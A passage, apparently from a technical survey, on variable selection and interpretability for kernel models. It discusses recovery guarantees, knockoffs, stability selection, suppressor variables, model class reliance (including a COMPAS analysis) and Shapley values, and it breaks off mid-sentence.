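xRFM's main advance for interpretability is that different leaves can rely on different inputs. Beaglehole and colleagues show this with a simulated function that depends on $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ when $x_0$ is positive, and on $x_9$, $x_{11}$ and $x_{13}$ otherwise. xRFM split the data on $x_0$ and then found the right three inputs in each half. With a single RFM, all seven inputs would appear relevant, which is correct but doesn't show that no prediction uses more than four of them.

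Each leaf matrix describes slopes only within its own leaf, so it omits any jump in the prediction when a point crosses into another leaf. In the simulated example, $x_0$ is not among the three inputs for either leaf, although changing its sign changes the whole formula. An accurate account of an xRFM prediction therefore has to include the splits, and a split direction may combine many inputs.

### When a matrix mixes the inputs

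Like the combinations that RegFeaL can learn, a full matrix can simplify a predictor without dropping any input. Suppose the predictor depends only on the sum $x_1+x_2$. Then $G$ is proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has one nonzero eigenvalue. The predictor varies along a single direction, so the matrix is as simple as it could be, but someone who wants a forecast still has to measure both inputs. The diagonal shows this correctly, with two equal entries, whereas a report of "one relevant feature" would suggest otherwise. The combination may also be hard to interpret, as with a weighted sum of barometer fall and letters.

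Camattari, Guastavino and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Feature Understanding and Sparsity Enhancement via 2-Layered kernel machines (2L-FUSE)*. Their method learns a full matrix by minimising cross-validation error and keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues, so the resulting features are linear combinations of the original inputs. With a diagonal matrix, the same procedure discards original inputs instead. They describe both versions as feature reduction, so a "minimal set of features" may refer to either the original inputs or combinations of them.

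Mixing the inputs can also reveal structure that separate weights cannot express. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained RFM to add two numbers modulo 61, where sums wrap around after 60. Each number has 61 yes/no inputs, one for each possible value, for a total of 122. After training on a random half of the sums, RFM predicted all the others correctly. The learned matrices encoded symmetries of addition, such as the fact that adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the sum unchanged.

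In another run, Tomàs and colleagues trained RFM with a Gaussian kernel on every sum except those of a number with itself, and it got 0% of the held-out sums right. When they also removed one randomly chosen sum from the training data, its accuracy on the held-out sums rose to 98%. Both training sets involve all 122 inputs, so one could hardly tell the failed model from the successful one by listing their inputs.

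## When the selected inputs are the relevant ones

A predictor can ignore every input it drops even though some of those inputs are relevant. Statisticians judge the selection by two standards. Screening requires the selected set to contain every relevant input, and exact recovery also requires it to contain no others. If 5 of 100 inputs are relevant, a set of 60 that includes those 5 meets the standard for screening but not for exact recovery, and so does the full set of 100. Most theorems about selection show that the probability of success approaches 1 as the sample grows, without giving a sufficient sample size.

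### What DENOVAS guarantees

Rosasco and colleagues prove a screening result. Let $R$ be the set of relevant inputs and $\hat R_n$ the set of inputs with a nonzero derivative norm in the exact DENOVAS solution for $n$ training points. Then

$$P\left(R\subseteq\hat R_n\right)\to1 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty,$$

under four conditions:

- The kernel is bounded and twice continuously differentiable, and its derivative functions are bounded.
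- The outcomes are bounded.
- Some function in the RKHS attains the lowest expected squared error possible in that space.
- The penalty strength $\tau$ shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that $\sqrt n\,\tau^2$ grows without limit. For example, $\tau=n^{-1/5}$ qualifies. It equals 0.40 at 100 points and 0.10 at 100,000.

Theorem 11 in the journal version (Theorem 5 in the preprint) states that the inputs DENOVAS selects include all the relevant ones. The researchers therefore call the method a "safe filter" and leave the converse to future work. In both versions, the paper's summary of its main results mistakenly reverses the inclusion to $\hat R_n\subseteq R$, which would mean that DENOVAS keeps no irrelevant inputs.

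The proof shows why the theorem guarantees that DENOVAS eventually keeps the relevant inputs but not that it drops the irrelevant ones. As the sample grows, the DENOVAS solution approaches the best function in the RKHS, and its derivative norms approach that function's. An input whose norm is 0.5 in the best function ends up with an estimated norm near 0.5, so it is kept. If the norm is zero, the estimate approaches zero but may stay slightly positive at every sample size, so the input may never be dropped. A method that always kept every input would also satisfy the theorem, so the evidence that DENOVAS drops irrelevant inputs comes from its experiments.

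An input is relevant here if the best function in the chosen space depends on it. With a linear kernel and the outcome $x_1x_2$ from the DENOVAS experiments, the best linear function is zero, so neither input is relevant and the method can drop both without contradicting the theorem.

### A Gaussian kernel falls outside the theorem

The third condition fails for a Gaussian kernel in the case that variable selection is meant for. The only function in the Gaussian space that does not depend on a continuous input is the zero function (see the section on dropped inputs). Suppose the average outcome depends on $x_1$ but not on $x_2$, and the data fill some region. Functions in the space can come arbitrarily close to this target in squared error, so only the target could attain the minimum. The target is not in the space, so no function in the space attains the minimum and the theorem does not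 apply. This conclusion is an inference from the two results, and Rosasco and colleagues do not discuss it. The theorem does apply to a polynomial kernel with a positive constant if the target is a polynomial of low enough degree.

For independent inputs, a different argument rescues the screening result with a Gaussian kernel. This is also an inference, built from three facts:

1. DENOVAS predictions approach the true function in squared error even when the true function is outside the space. If $x_1$ accounts for some of the true function's variance, it must therefore account for nearly as much of the fitted function's variance once the sample is large.
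2. By the Poincaré inequality, the variance due to $x_1$ is at most a constant times the squared derivative norm. The population derivative norm for $x_1$ therefore cannot shrink to zero.
3. The squared sample norm differs from the squared population norm by at most a constant times $\|f\|^2/\sqrt n$. The zero function has an objective of at most $M^2$, where $M$ is the largest possible absolute outcome, so the fitted function satisfies $\|f\|^2\le M^2/(\tau\nu)$. The difference therefore vanishes if $\sqrt n\,\tau$ grows without limit.

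DENOVAS then keeps $x_1$ with probability approaching 1. The argument requires a finite Poincaré constant, so it fails if the values of $x_1$ have a gap.

### Thresholding the norms of an ordinary fit

He, Wang and Lv (2018), in *Scalable Kernel-Based Variable Selection with Sparsistency*, obtain exact recovery with a simpler method. ("Sparsistency" is a common name for exact recovery in the limit.) They fit ordinary kernel ridge regression, compute the squared derivative norm for each input, and keep the inputs whose squared norms exceed a cut-off. The method has no derivative penalty, so every estimated norm can be positive, and only the cut-off excludes inputs.

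Their theorem states that the selected set equals the relevant set with a probability that approaches 1. It has three main assumptions. The kernel and its derivative functions are bounded. The target lies in the RKHS and is smoother than membership alone requires, by an amount that a number $r$ between ½ and 1 describes. Every relevant input has a squared derivative norm above a floor proportional to

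$$n^{-\frac{2r-1}{2(2r+1)}}\,(\log n)^{\xi}\,\log d,$$

where $\xi$ is a constant that is large enough for the floor to exceed the estimation error.

The cut-off is half this floor. He et al. prove that, in large samples, all the estimated squared norms are simultaneously within half the floor of their true values, so the relevant inputs fall above the cut-off and the irrelevant ones below it.

Even in the best case, $r=1$, the floor falls only roughly as $n^{-1/6}$, so detecting a squared norm half as large takes about 64 times as much data. With $r=0.75$ it takes about 1,000 times as much. Users can't calculate the cut-off, because it depends on $r$ and an unknown constant. In practice, He and colleagues split the data in half at random many times and choose the cut-off that makes the selections from the two halves agree best, a step their theorem does not cover.

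They recommend the Gaussian kernel when nothing is known about the target, and note that the theorem then requires the target to lie in the Gaussian space. They call this space "fairly large" because its functions can approximate any continuous function, but it doesn't contain every continuous function. With a Gaussian kernel and continuous inputs, the theorem has the same problem as the one for DENOVAS and covers only targets that depend on every input, so there are no irrelevant inputs to exclude. (This too is an inference.) The 2025 theorem of Ruan and colleagues on learned input weights does cover sparse targets with a Gaussian kernel.

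The simulations by He and colleagues all use a Gaussian kernel and sparse targets. The method's theorem does not apply in this setting, but the method still did well. In one design, the outcome was $20x_1x_2x_3+5x_4^2+5x_5$ plus noise. The table shows in how many of 50 runs each method selected exactly the five relevant inputs. The two alternative methods score each input separately by its association with the outcome.

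| Points | Inputs | Correlated inputs | Derivative norms | Distance correlation | Quantile-based screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 500 | No | 49 | 48 | 22 |
| 500 | 50,000 | No | 47 | 38 | 8 |
| 500 | 50,000 | Yes | 47 | 46 | 7 |

The formula that generates the "correlated" inputs gives any two a correlation of only about 0.04, so these results show little about near-duplicates. All five relevant inputs also have main effects, because the inputs are positive and a larger $x_1$, for example, raises the average of $x_1x_2x_3$. The relevant inputs in the other design have main effects too, so neither design tests interactions that can't be detected by considering each input alone.

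In that other design, the paper's conclusion that its method outperforms the alternatives clearly holds for screening, but not for exact recovery. In each of the eight settings, the derivative norms missed a relevant input in at most one of 50 runs, but in seven settings they selected irrelevant inputs in 5 to 18 runs. Distance correlation missed relevant inputs in 8 to 22 runs and almost never selected irrelevant ones. It achieved exact recovery more often than the derivative norms in four of the eight settings.

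He and colleagues also analysed 464 days of supermarket data, with the number of customers as the outcome and the sales of 6,398 products as inputs. Their method selected 10 products and had an average test error of 0.369, compared with 0.374 and 0.388 for the two alternative methods, which selected 7 each. They selected the products using all 464 days, including those they later tested on, so these errors are probably too low. The difference of 0.005 between the two lowest errors is weak evidence that the longer list is better.

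The method's clearest advantage is that it needs only on the order of $n^3+n^2d$ operations. For 500 points and 50,000 inputs, that is about 13 billion, which an ordinary computer can handle. For the same data, the full matrix in DENOVAS would take up about 5 million gigabytes.

*Flexible Variable Selection for Recovering Sparsity in Nonadditive Nonparametric Models* (Fang, Kim and Schaumont, 2012) also proves exact recovery for learned input weights under certain conditions. For Gaussian processes, Cai reports that researchers recently proved selection guarantees for hierarchical priors, but that the question remains open for plain ARD, the version most people use.

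### How much data any method needs

Comminges and Dalalyan (2011), in *Tight conditions for consistency of variable selection*, ask when exact recovery is possible at all, whatever the method. They consider functions on the unit cube with $s$ relevant inputs out of $d$, and make two assumptions that use quantities from earlier sections. The first limits how steep the function is. For smooth periodic functions, it requires every squared derivative norm to be at most $4\pi^2L$. The second requires every relevant input to satisfy

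$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}\left(f(X)\mid X_{-a}\right)\right]\ge\kappa,$$

where $X$ is uniform on the cube. The left side is the numerator of the total Sobol' index. Together, the assumptions exclude relevant inputs whose only effect is a tiny, fast ripple.

If the number of relevant inputs stays fixed, recovery is possible when $(\log d)/n$ is below some constant, and no method can guarantee it when $(\log d)/n$ is above a larger constant. Adding irrelevant inputs therefore increases the number of data points needed only slowly, since going from a thousand inputs to a million doubles $\log d$. Linear regression has the same kind of limit. Earlier theorems for nonlinear methods allowed at most about $\log n$ inputs in total, which is about 14 for a million points.

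Relevant inputs require much more data than irrelevant ones. In an idealised version of the problem, where the whole function is observed through noise, recovery is possible only if the number of relevant inputs, $s$, is at most a constant times $\log n$, where $n$ is the sample size. Doubling $s$ therefore requires roughly squaring $n$. In linear regression, $s$ can grow almost as fast as $n$. Comminges and Dalalyan expect their $\log n$ limit to hold for ordinary regression data too, but have not proved it.

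The reason is that a general function of many inputs can take many more forms. Their method writes the function as a sum of waves and tests whether any wave that involves a given input is present. Each wave adds noise to the test, and in a favourable case the number of waves to check for each input grows from 2 with one relevant input to 8 with two, 60 with three, 228 with four and 1,334 with five.

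These theorems describe how the difficulty grows, but they give little idea of how much data to collect. One example has 100 uniform inputs, noise with variance 1, a function whose root mean square is at most 1, and $\kappa=0.5$. Even for the smoothest functions the assumptions allow, the theorem for regression data guarantees recovery only above about 122,000 points with two relevant inputs and 45 million with five. The corresponding impossibility result (with its free constant set to ¼) covers only samples of up to 3 points with two relevant inputs and 7 with five, so the number of points needed could be almost anywhere in between.

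The regression theorem also requires the density of the data to be above some positive level everywhere in the cube. The sufficient sample size grows with the inverse square of that level, so a region with a tenth of the average density can make the sufficient sample 100 times larger. The theorem doesn't cover data with a gap, or data from two barometers that always give identical readings, because no such level exists for them.

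Comminges and Dalalyan deliberately ignore computing time. In the worst case, their procedure examines every combination of up to $s$ inputs, or 1.3 million combinations for three inputs out of 200. IRKM, the reweighting algorithm from the previous section, never searches through pairs, which probably explains why it needs a sample that grows as $d^{1.5}$ rather than $\log d$ to find two inputs that matter only through their interaction. Practical methods may therefore need some of their data only because they avoid that search.

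### Why recovery always needs assumptions

Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that, for continuous data, no useful test can determine whether an input helps predict the outcome given the other inputs without assuming something about smoothness. Suppose a test's false alarm rate is at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which the input is irrelevant given the others. Then its chance of detecting a relevant input is also at most 5%, for every distribution and every sample size, which is no better than ignoring the data and calling the input relevant at random 5% of the time.

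Suppose that rain depends on both pressure and humidity. Now imagine a second world with almost the same data, except that the distant decimal places of the pressure reading encode the humidity. In that world, humidity adds nothing once the pressure is known, so a test with a 5% false positive rate reports an effect of humidity only 5% of the time. For any sample size, some encoding is so fine that the test can't distinguish the two worlds. The test therefore reports an effect only about 5% of the time in the first world too.

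The theorem does not make variable selection hopeless. It rules out a limit on false alarms that holds with no assumptions, while the results of Comminges and Dalalyan rule out recovery from too little data even with assumptions. Several assumptions make useful tests possible:

- *Smoothness.* A function that read humidity from the distant decimals of pressure would be extraordinarily jagged, so a limit on its slopes excludes it.
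- *Few possible values.* If the other inputs take only a few values, an analyst can compare days on which they are all identical.
- *A known input distribution.* If we know how humidity varies given pressure, we know that there is no code.

Shah and Peters's own test, the generalised covariance measure, takes the first route. It predicts both the outcome and the input being tested from the other inputs, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. One version uses kernel ridge regression for both predictions. The test is valid in large samples if both regressions are accurate enough, which roughly means that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$.

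The test can still miss relevant inputs. In the coin-flip example, $Y=X_1X_2$, the error in predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ is $X_1X_2$, and the error in predicting $X_1$ from $X_2$ is $X_1$. Their product is $X_2$, which averages zero, so the test doesn't detect that $X_1$ is relevant.

### Knockoffs

Someone with one data set usually wants to know how many of the selected inputs are likely to be wrong. Model-X knockoffs, which Emmanuel Candès and colleagues published in 2018, answer a version of this question by assuming a known input distribution. With a kernel model, the procedure could work like this:

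1. Create an artificial copy, or knockoff, of every input without looking at the outcomes. Swapping any input with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the inputs and knockoffs unchanged.
2. Fit kernel ridge regression to the inputs and knockoffs together, and compute a derivative norm for each.
3. For each input $a$, let $W_a$ be its norm minus the norm of its knockoff.
4. Choose a target error rate $q$ and find the smallest $t>0$ for which
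$$\frac{1+\#\{a: W_a\le -t\}}{\#\{a: W_a\ge t\}}\le q.$$
5. Select the inputs with $W_a\ge t$. If no such $t$ exists, select nothing.

An irrelevant input is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of large negative differences in score therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones come from irrelevant inputs.

Suppose ten inputs have the differences 9.1, 7.4, 6.0, 5.2, 3.8, 2.1, −1.7, 1.2, −0.9 and 0.4, and $q=0.2$. At $t=2.1$, six differences are at least 2.1 and none is −2.1 or lower, so the ratio is $1/6\approx0.17$. At $t=1.7$, the difference of −1.7 raises the ratio to $2/6\approx0.33$, and it stays above 0.2 at every lower cut-off. The procedure therefore selects the first six inputs.

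Knockoffs must preserve the correlations between inputs as well as their individual distributions. Shuffled copies, like those in the NVSD experiments, don't preserve these correlations. If one barometer is irrelevant only because it nearly duplicates another, a kernel model may still give it a sizeable norm. That norm would easily exceed a shuffled copy's, so the barometer would look relevant. A proper knockoff keeps the correlation, which makes the comparison fair. If two barometers are exact duplicates, each must equal its own knockoff, so both differences in norm are zero and the procedure selects neither. This is correct if the question is what each barometer adds given the other.

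The procedure guarantees a false discovery rate of at most $q$. This rate is the share of selected inputs that are irrelevant, averaged over repeated data sets, with the share counted as zero when nothing is selected. With $q=0.2$, half the inputs selected from a particular data set may still be irrelevant, and an individual selected input does not have an 80% chance of being relevant. If no input is relevant, every selection is entirely wrong, so the guarantee means that the procedure selects something in at most 20% of data sets.

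The guarantee holds at any sample size, even if the kernel model is wrong. If the RKHS does not contain the target, or derivative norms rank the inputs badly, relevant inputs are harder to find, but the limit on false discoveries does not rise. The guarantee does require knowing the input distribution. Analysts usually have to estimate it, and errors in the estimate can push the false discovery rate above $q$.

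Knockoffs are poorly suited to very sparse problems. The numerator in step 4 is at least 1, so any nonempty list has at least $1/q$ inputs, which is 5 for $q=0.2$ and 10 for $q=0.1$. The NVSD simulations have six relevant inputs, so the procedure could never return exactly the right list at $q=0.1$.

In 2021, Xiaowu Dai, Xiang Lyu and Lexin Li adapted knockoffs to kernel additive models. Their method approximates each one-input function with random features, repeats the selection on many random subsamples and scores each input by how often it is selected. They prove that the method controls the false discovery rate at any sample size, and that it finds all the relevant inputs in the limit of large samples if the additive model is right. It may miss inputs that matter only through interactions.

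### Stability selection and inclusion probabilities

Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, needs no artificial inputs. It runs a selection method on many random halves of the data and keeps the inputs that appear in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs, such as 90%. If each run selects $m$ of the $d$ inputs on average, then

$$\text{expected number of irrelevant inputs kept}\le\frac{m^2}{(2\pi-1)\,d}.$$

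With 1,000 inputs, 10 selections per run and $\pi=0.9$, the limit is 0.125, or about one wrong input in every eight data sets. With the 18 inputs of the NVSD simulations and 6 selections per run, it is 2.5, which is too weak to be much use. The formula also assumes that every irrelevant input is equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful when some of them are correlated with relevant inputs. Shah and Richard Samworth removed this assumption in 2013, but their limit applies to inputs that the method rarely selects rather than to irrelevant inputs, so it doesn't cover irrelevant inputs that the method selects consistently.

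Near-duplicate inputs can cause stability selection to drop relevant variables. If a lasso picks one of two similar barometers in half of the runs and the other in the rest, neither reaches the 90% threshold, so stability selection drops both, even if pressure is the best predictor of rain.

Bayesian methods report an inclusion probability for each input, which is the probability that it is relevant given the data, the model and the prior. SelectPFN, the 2026 network from the section on groups, approximates Bayesian selection. Inclusion probabilities describe the observed data set, so they are easier to interpret than a false discovery rate. If three selected inputs have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the expected number of irrelevant inputs among them is $0.05+0.10+0.40=0.55$. This number is correct only if the model and the prior are correct, whereas knockoffs remain valid even if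 the model of the outcome is wrong.

Two barometers with nearly identical readings may each have an inclusion probability of about 0.5, even though the probability that at least one of them is relevant is close to 1. Selecting only inputs above 0.5 could then exclude both, so it helps to also report joint probabilities for groups of similar inputs.

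## Whether a list of selected inputs is a faithful explanation

Suppose a method keeps the barometer and drops the letters, and the refitted forecast ignores the letters. The list of kept inputs then describes the model's own structure and doesn't come from a separate program that examines the model afterwards. Calling the list a faithful explanation of the model for that reason goes one step further, though most of the argument for doing so is sound.

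### The argument step by step

1. The predictor is a function of the selected inputs alone, $f(x)=g(x_S)$.
2. If the selected inputs stay fixed, changing any other input therefore cannot change the output.
3. So it is true that the model does not use the other inputs.
4. So the list is a faithful explanation of the model.

Step 1 is a property of the formula, so anyone who has the formula can check it. It holds for a refit on the selected inputs and for learned input weights that are exactly zero, but not for ARD. It can also fail because of how the software handles missing data. If the barometer breaks and the software estimates its reading from the other columns, the dropped inputs affect the forecast through that estimate.

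Step 2 is plain logic, and step 3 gives a surprisingly strong result. If the model keeps 4 of 40 inputs, step 3 makes 36 claims, one for each dropped input, and each claim covers every possible data point. Testing a black box on a sample of points cannot establish claims that general.

Step 4 goes too far, because the list supports weaker conclusions about the inputs it includes than about those it omits. If $f$ depends on an input, it follows only that some two points differing in that input alone have different outputs. In $f(x)=x_1+0.001\,x_2$, with both inputs on the same scale, both belong on the list, but $x_2$ has little effect on the output. The list is therefore poor evidence that the barometer drives the forecast, even though it is good evidence that the model does not use letters.

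### Proxies and protected attributes

The condition in step 2, that the selected inputs stay fixed, matters most when inputs carry some of the same information. For example, a lender trains a model on its staff's past ratings of applicants. The staff gave everyone 50 points but took off 10 for members of one group, who make up half of the applicants. The lender removes group membership from the data, which leaves only the applicant's district. Each group has its own district, where 90% of its members live.

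The most accurate predictor now gives 41 points to applicants from one district and 49 to those from the other. The average prediction is 41.8 for the penalised group and 48.2 for everyone else, so 6.4 of the original 10 points remain. The model does not use group membership, but it has still learned most of the staff's penalty because the district acts as a proxy for the group. A selection method can produce the same situation without anyone intending it, by dropping one of two nearly identical inputs.

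Conversely, a model may use a protected attribute only to remove its influence from other inputs, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose two equally able groups of the same size take a hiring test, and one group scores 10 points lower because of how the questions are worded. An accurate predictor of ability adds the 10 points back, so group membership is on the list of selected inputs, but both groups get the same average prediction. If ability has a standard deviation of 10 points within each group, removing group membership and using the best linear predictor from the test score alone would create an average gap of 8 points between the groups.

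Whether a protected attribute is on the list is a poor guide to how the model's predictions differ between groups. An auditor has to compare the predictions group by group, which requires recording the attribute even if it isn't an input to the model.

### An input that only cancels noise

Group membership in the hiring example is a suppressor variable, meaning an input that is unrelated to the outcome but improves predictions by cleaning up another input. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the simplest version:

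$$y=z,\qquad x_1=z+n,\qquad x_2=n,$$

with $z$ and $n$ independent. They had brain recordings in mind, where $n$ might be the heartbeat, but it works for the weather too. Let $z$ be the true fall in pressure, and suppose it determines the rain exactly. The hall barometer's reading $x_1$ also drifts with the warmth of the hall, $n$, and $x_2$ is a thermometer in the hall, in matching units. Since $x_1-x_2=z$, the predictor $x_1-x_2$ is always right. It weights the thermometer as heavily as the barometer, although the warmth of the hall has nothing to do with rain.

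If $z$ and $n$ are standard normal, the barometer alone explains half of the variance in rain and the thermometer alone explains none, but together they explain all of it. Ruan and colleagues define the relevant inputs as the smallest set that suffices to predict the outcome. Here that set contains both instruments, so by this definition a good selection method should keep the thermometer.

A sparsity penalty does not solve the problem, because it removes the suppressor (the thermometer) only after most of the accuracy is lost. With the lasso penalty $\lambda(|w_1|+|w_2|)$ added to the expected squared error, $\lambda=0.2$ gives weights of 0.80 and −0.70 and a squared error of 0.05. The thermometer's weight reaches zero only at $\lambda=2/3$, where the squared error is 0.56, compared with 1 for always predicting the average.

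The weight on a suppressor can exceed the weight on the informative input. In another example from the 2013 paper, two classes differ only in their average on $x_1$, but the noise in the two inputs is correlated, and the best classifier gives $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$. Haufe and colleagues also simulated 64 measurement channels on a square grid, with a signal in two corners and a distractor that overlapped it in one of them. A lasso-type penalty gave sparse weights, but some of the largest were in a corner with no signal. The correlation between the weights and the true signal pattern was 0.44 with no penalty, 0.65 with the lasso-type penalty and 0.76 with a ridge-type penalty, so sparsity helped less than plain shrinkage in this test.

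### Is it enough to be true of the model?

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how popular explanation methods behave in a similar problem, where the noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$ is correlated and only $x_1$ differs between two classes. The table shows the values of the paper's formulas for a noise correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5.

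| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the best classifier | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Rise in squared error when the weight becomes zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the input | 1.91 | 0.51 |

The second row is a common test of whether an explanation is faithful, in which an input is important if removing it hurts the model. The suppressor passes this test. Wilming and colleagues regard this as a failure because they require an important input to be statistically associated with the outcome.

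The natural reply is that these scores describe the model correctly. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, a 2021 preprint by several of the same researchers, itself distinguishes inputs that influence a model's decisions from inputs that are related to the target. The predictor $x_1-x_2$ does use the thermometer, because entering a different temperature changes the forecast. A list that left the thermometer out would therefore be unfaithful. If a reader concludes from the list that warmth and rain are related, the error is the reader's.

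This reply is right about the list, but "uses" is ambiguous. Haufe and colleagues (2024) observe that the output of such a model does not vary with the suppressor in the world. If someone lights a fire in the hall, the barometer and thermometer readings both shift, the shifts cancel, and the forecast stays the same. So the forecast depends on the thermometer reading in the formula but not on how warm the hall is. Someone told that "the model bases its forecast on the temperature of the hall" would expect the forecast to change when the hall warms up.

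For linear models, the 2013 paper proposes replacing the weights with each input's covariance with the model's output. In the weather example this gives 1 for the barometer and 0 for the thermometer. In the 64-channel simulation it raised the correlation with the true pattern to at least 0.96. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to nonlinear models by applying a similar correction to a simple local approximation of the model.

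However, the covariance shows which inputs vary with the predictor's output, whereas the list shows which inputs the predictor uses, and the covariance fails in cases that matter for kernel methods. If the predictor uses one of two near-duplicate barometers, its output is also correlated with the other, so an input that the model ignores gets a large score. When the outcome is the product of two coin flips coded as ±1, each flip has zero covariance with the output, although the predictor depends only on the two flips. Requiring each input to be associated with the outcome on its own would exclude both flips, yet finding such interactions is one of the main reasons to use a kernel model. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one input at a time and that nonlinear cases need more work.

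It therefore seems best to report two facts about each input instead of one.

| Input | The model uses it | Related to the outcome by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hall barometer | Yes | Yes |
| Hall thermometer | Yes | No |
| Duplicate barometer that the method dropped | No | Yes |
| Letters | No | No |

A coin flip would have the same entries as the thermometer. An input with the entries "yes" and "no" may either cancel noise or take part in an interaction, and finding out which requires looking at how it combines with the other inputs.

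### Equally accurate models can use different inputs

So far the predictor has been fixed. But the data usually allow many predictors of about the same accuracy, and a list describes only one of them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose studying all of them together. They measure how much a model relies on an input by the ratio

$$\mathrm{MR}(f)=\frac{\text{expected loss with the input shuffled}}{\text{expected loss}}.$$

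A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest reliance among all models in a chosen class whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of a reference model's.

The range can be very wide. For example, if two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.99 and $y=x_1$ plus noise with variance 0.5, the true relationship $f=x_1$ has a reliance on $x_1$ of 5. The predictor $0.99x_2$ has a squared error 4% higher than that of $f$ and a reliance of exactly 1, which means it does not rely on $x_1$. The predictor $2.58x_1-1.58x_2$ has an error 10% higher and a reliance of 25. With a tolerance of 10%, the range for linear models runs from 1 to at least 25.

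A single sparse fit thus supports the claim that some accurate model needs only the selected inputs. People often want the stronger claim that no accurate model can do without a given input, which one fit can't establish. Model class reliance can establish it for the chosen class if the lower end of the range is above 1. If the upper end is close to 1, no accurate model in the class relies much on the input, and Fisher and colleagues suggest that this could be a reason to drop it.

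They show how to compute bounds on the range for kernel models with a limited RKHS norm, and they apply the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They had the scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, but not the formula, so they used a class of Gaussian-kernel predictors to predict the scores, with a tolerance of about 10%.

| Inputs | Reliance of the reference model | Range over accurate models |
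|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Some accurate kernel predictor of COMPAS scores doesn't use race or sex, so a sparse method could easily return a list without them, but that list would be no evidence about COMPAS. The upper end of 1.56 is more informative because it means that shuffling race and sex can't raise the loss of any accurate model in the class by more than 56%. To apply this limit to COMPAS, the researchers have to assume that some accurate model in the class relies on race and sex, or on unmeasured proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does.

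The norm limit also prevents any model in the class, accurate or not, from having a reliance above 3.61 on age, prior offences and felony charge, so the true reliance of COMPAS on them may be higher. Fisher and colleagues note that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race when arrest rates differ between groups. Some of the reliance in the table's second row may therefore be indirect reliance on race.

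### Shapley values for a kernel predictor

Another approach leaves the predictor as it is and explains its predictions one at a time by giving each input a score. The most popular scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory. They require a value $v(S)$ for each set $S$ of inputs, which is the prediction when only those inputs are known. An input's Shapley value is the change in $v$ when that input is added to the known inputs, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. The Shapley values sum to the prediction minus $v(\emptyset)$, the prediction with no inputs known.

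A formula that needs every input doesn't define an output when some are missing, so each method has to define one. RKHS-SHAP, which Siu Lun Chau and colleagues introduced in 2022, averages the prediction over possible values of the missing inputs. For a product kernel such as the Gaussian, this only requires averaging the missing inputs' factors in each similarity. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) replaces those factors with 1, which requires no background data or sampling. Its algorithm computes all $d$ Shapley values exactly in time that grows with $d^2$, even though the values depend on every subset of the inputs and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets.

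The choice between the two rules matters. The table applies both to the original three-day weather model on a steady day with one letter, when the forecast is 0.46 mm.

| Rule for missing inputs | Starting value | Barometer | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the three training days | 1.26 | −1.00 | +0.20 |
| Replace the kernel factor with 1 | 2.26 | −1.56 | −0.25 |

Both sets of scores are exact, yet the same letter raises the same forecast under one rule and lowers it under the other. The starting value of 2.26 mm is also higher than any forecast this model can produce. A kernel factor of 1 means a perfect match, so removing an input by setting its factor to 1 treats the day as matching every training day on that input at once, which is impossible if the training days differ. The rule is convenient for computing, but it gives "the effect of the letter" an unusual meaning.

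After a refit on the barometer alone, both Shapley methods give the letters exactly zero. Exact sparsity therefore removes the disagreement between the two methods about dropped inputs.

### True to the model or true to the data

Averaging over missing inputs can take their values from all the data or only from cases that resemble the known inputs. The first approach, used in the table, ignores how inputs depend on each other. Chen and colleagues call it "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". RKHS-SHAP can do either.

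Suppose the predictor is $f=x_1$, and a dropped input $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.95 with $x_1$. Both inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and both equal 2 in the case being explained. Averaging over all the data gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Averaging over similar cases gives them scores of 1.05 and 0.95. The dropped input gets nearly half the credit, even though the predictor doesn't use it, because knowing $x_2$ helps someone guess the prediction.

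That would mislead a rejected loan applicant, but it may suit a biologist, who doesn't care which of two equivalent genes the model used.

However, neither version always gives suppressors a score of zero. Take the forecast $x_1-x_2$ with standard normal $z$ and $n$, on a day when the barometer reads 1 and the thermometer reads 0. Averaging over all the data gives them scores of 1 and 0, but the thermometer's score is minus its reading, so it is zero only when the reading is zero. Averaging over similar cases gives 0.75 and 0.25, so the thermometer has a positive score even at its average reading. Wilming and colleagues derive the same pattern for their classification problem.

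### An impossibility theorem for attributions

In a 2024 paper, Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved a more general limit on attribution methods with two properties. The scores must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and each input's score for a sum of functions must equal the sum of its scores for the individual functions. Common versions of Shapley values have both properties. They showed that if the class of possible models is rich enough, using such scores to infer how the model behaves near a data point can be no better than guessing.

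One input is enough to see why. Let $x$ be uniform on $[-1,1]$ and compare

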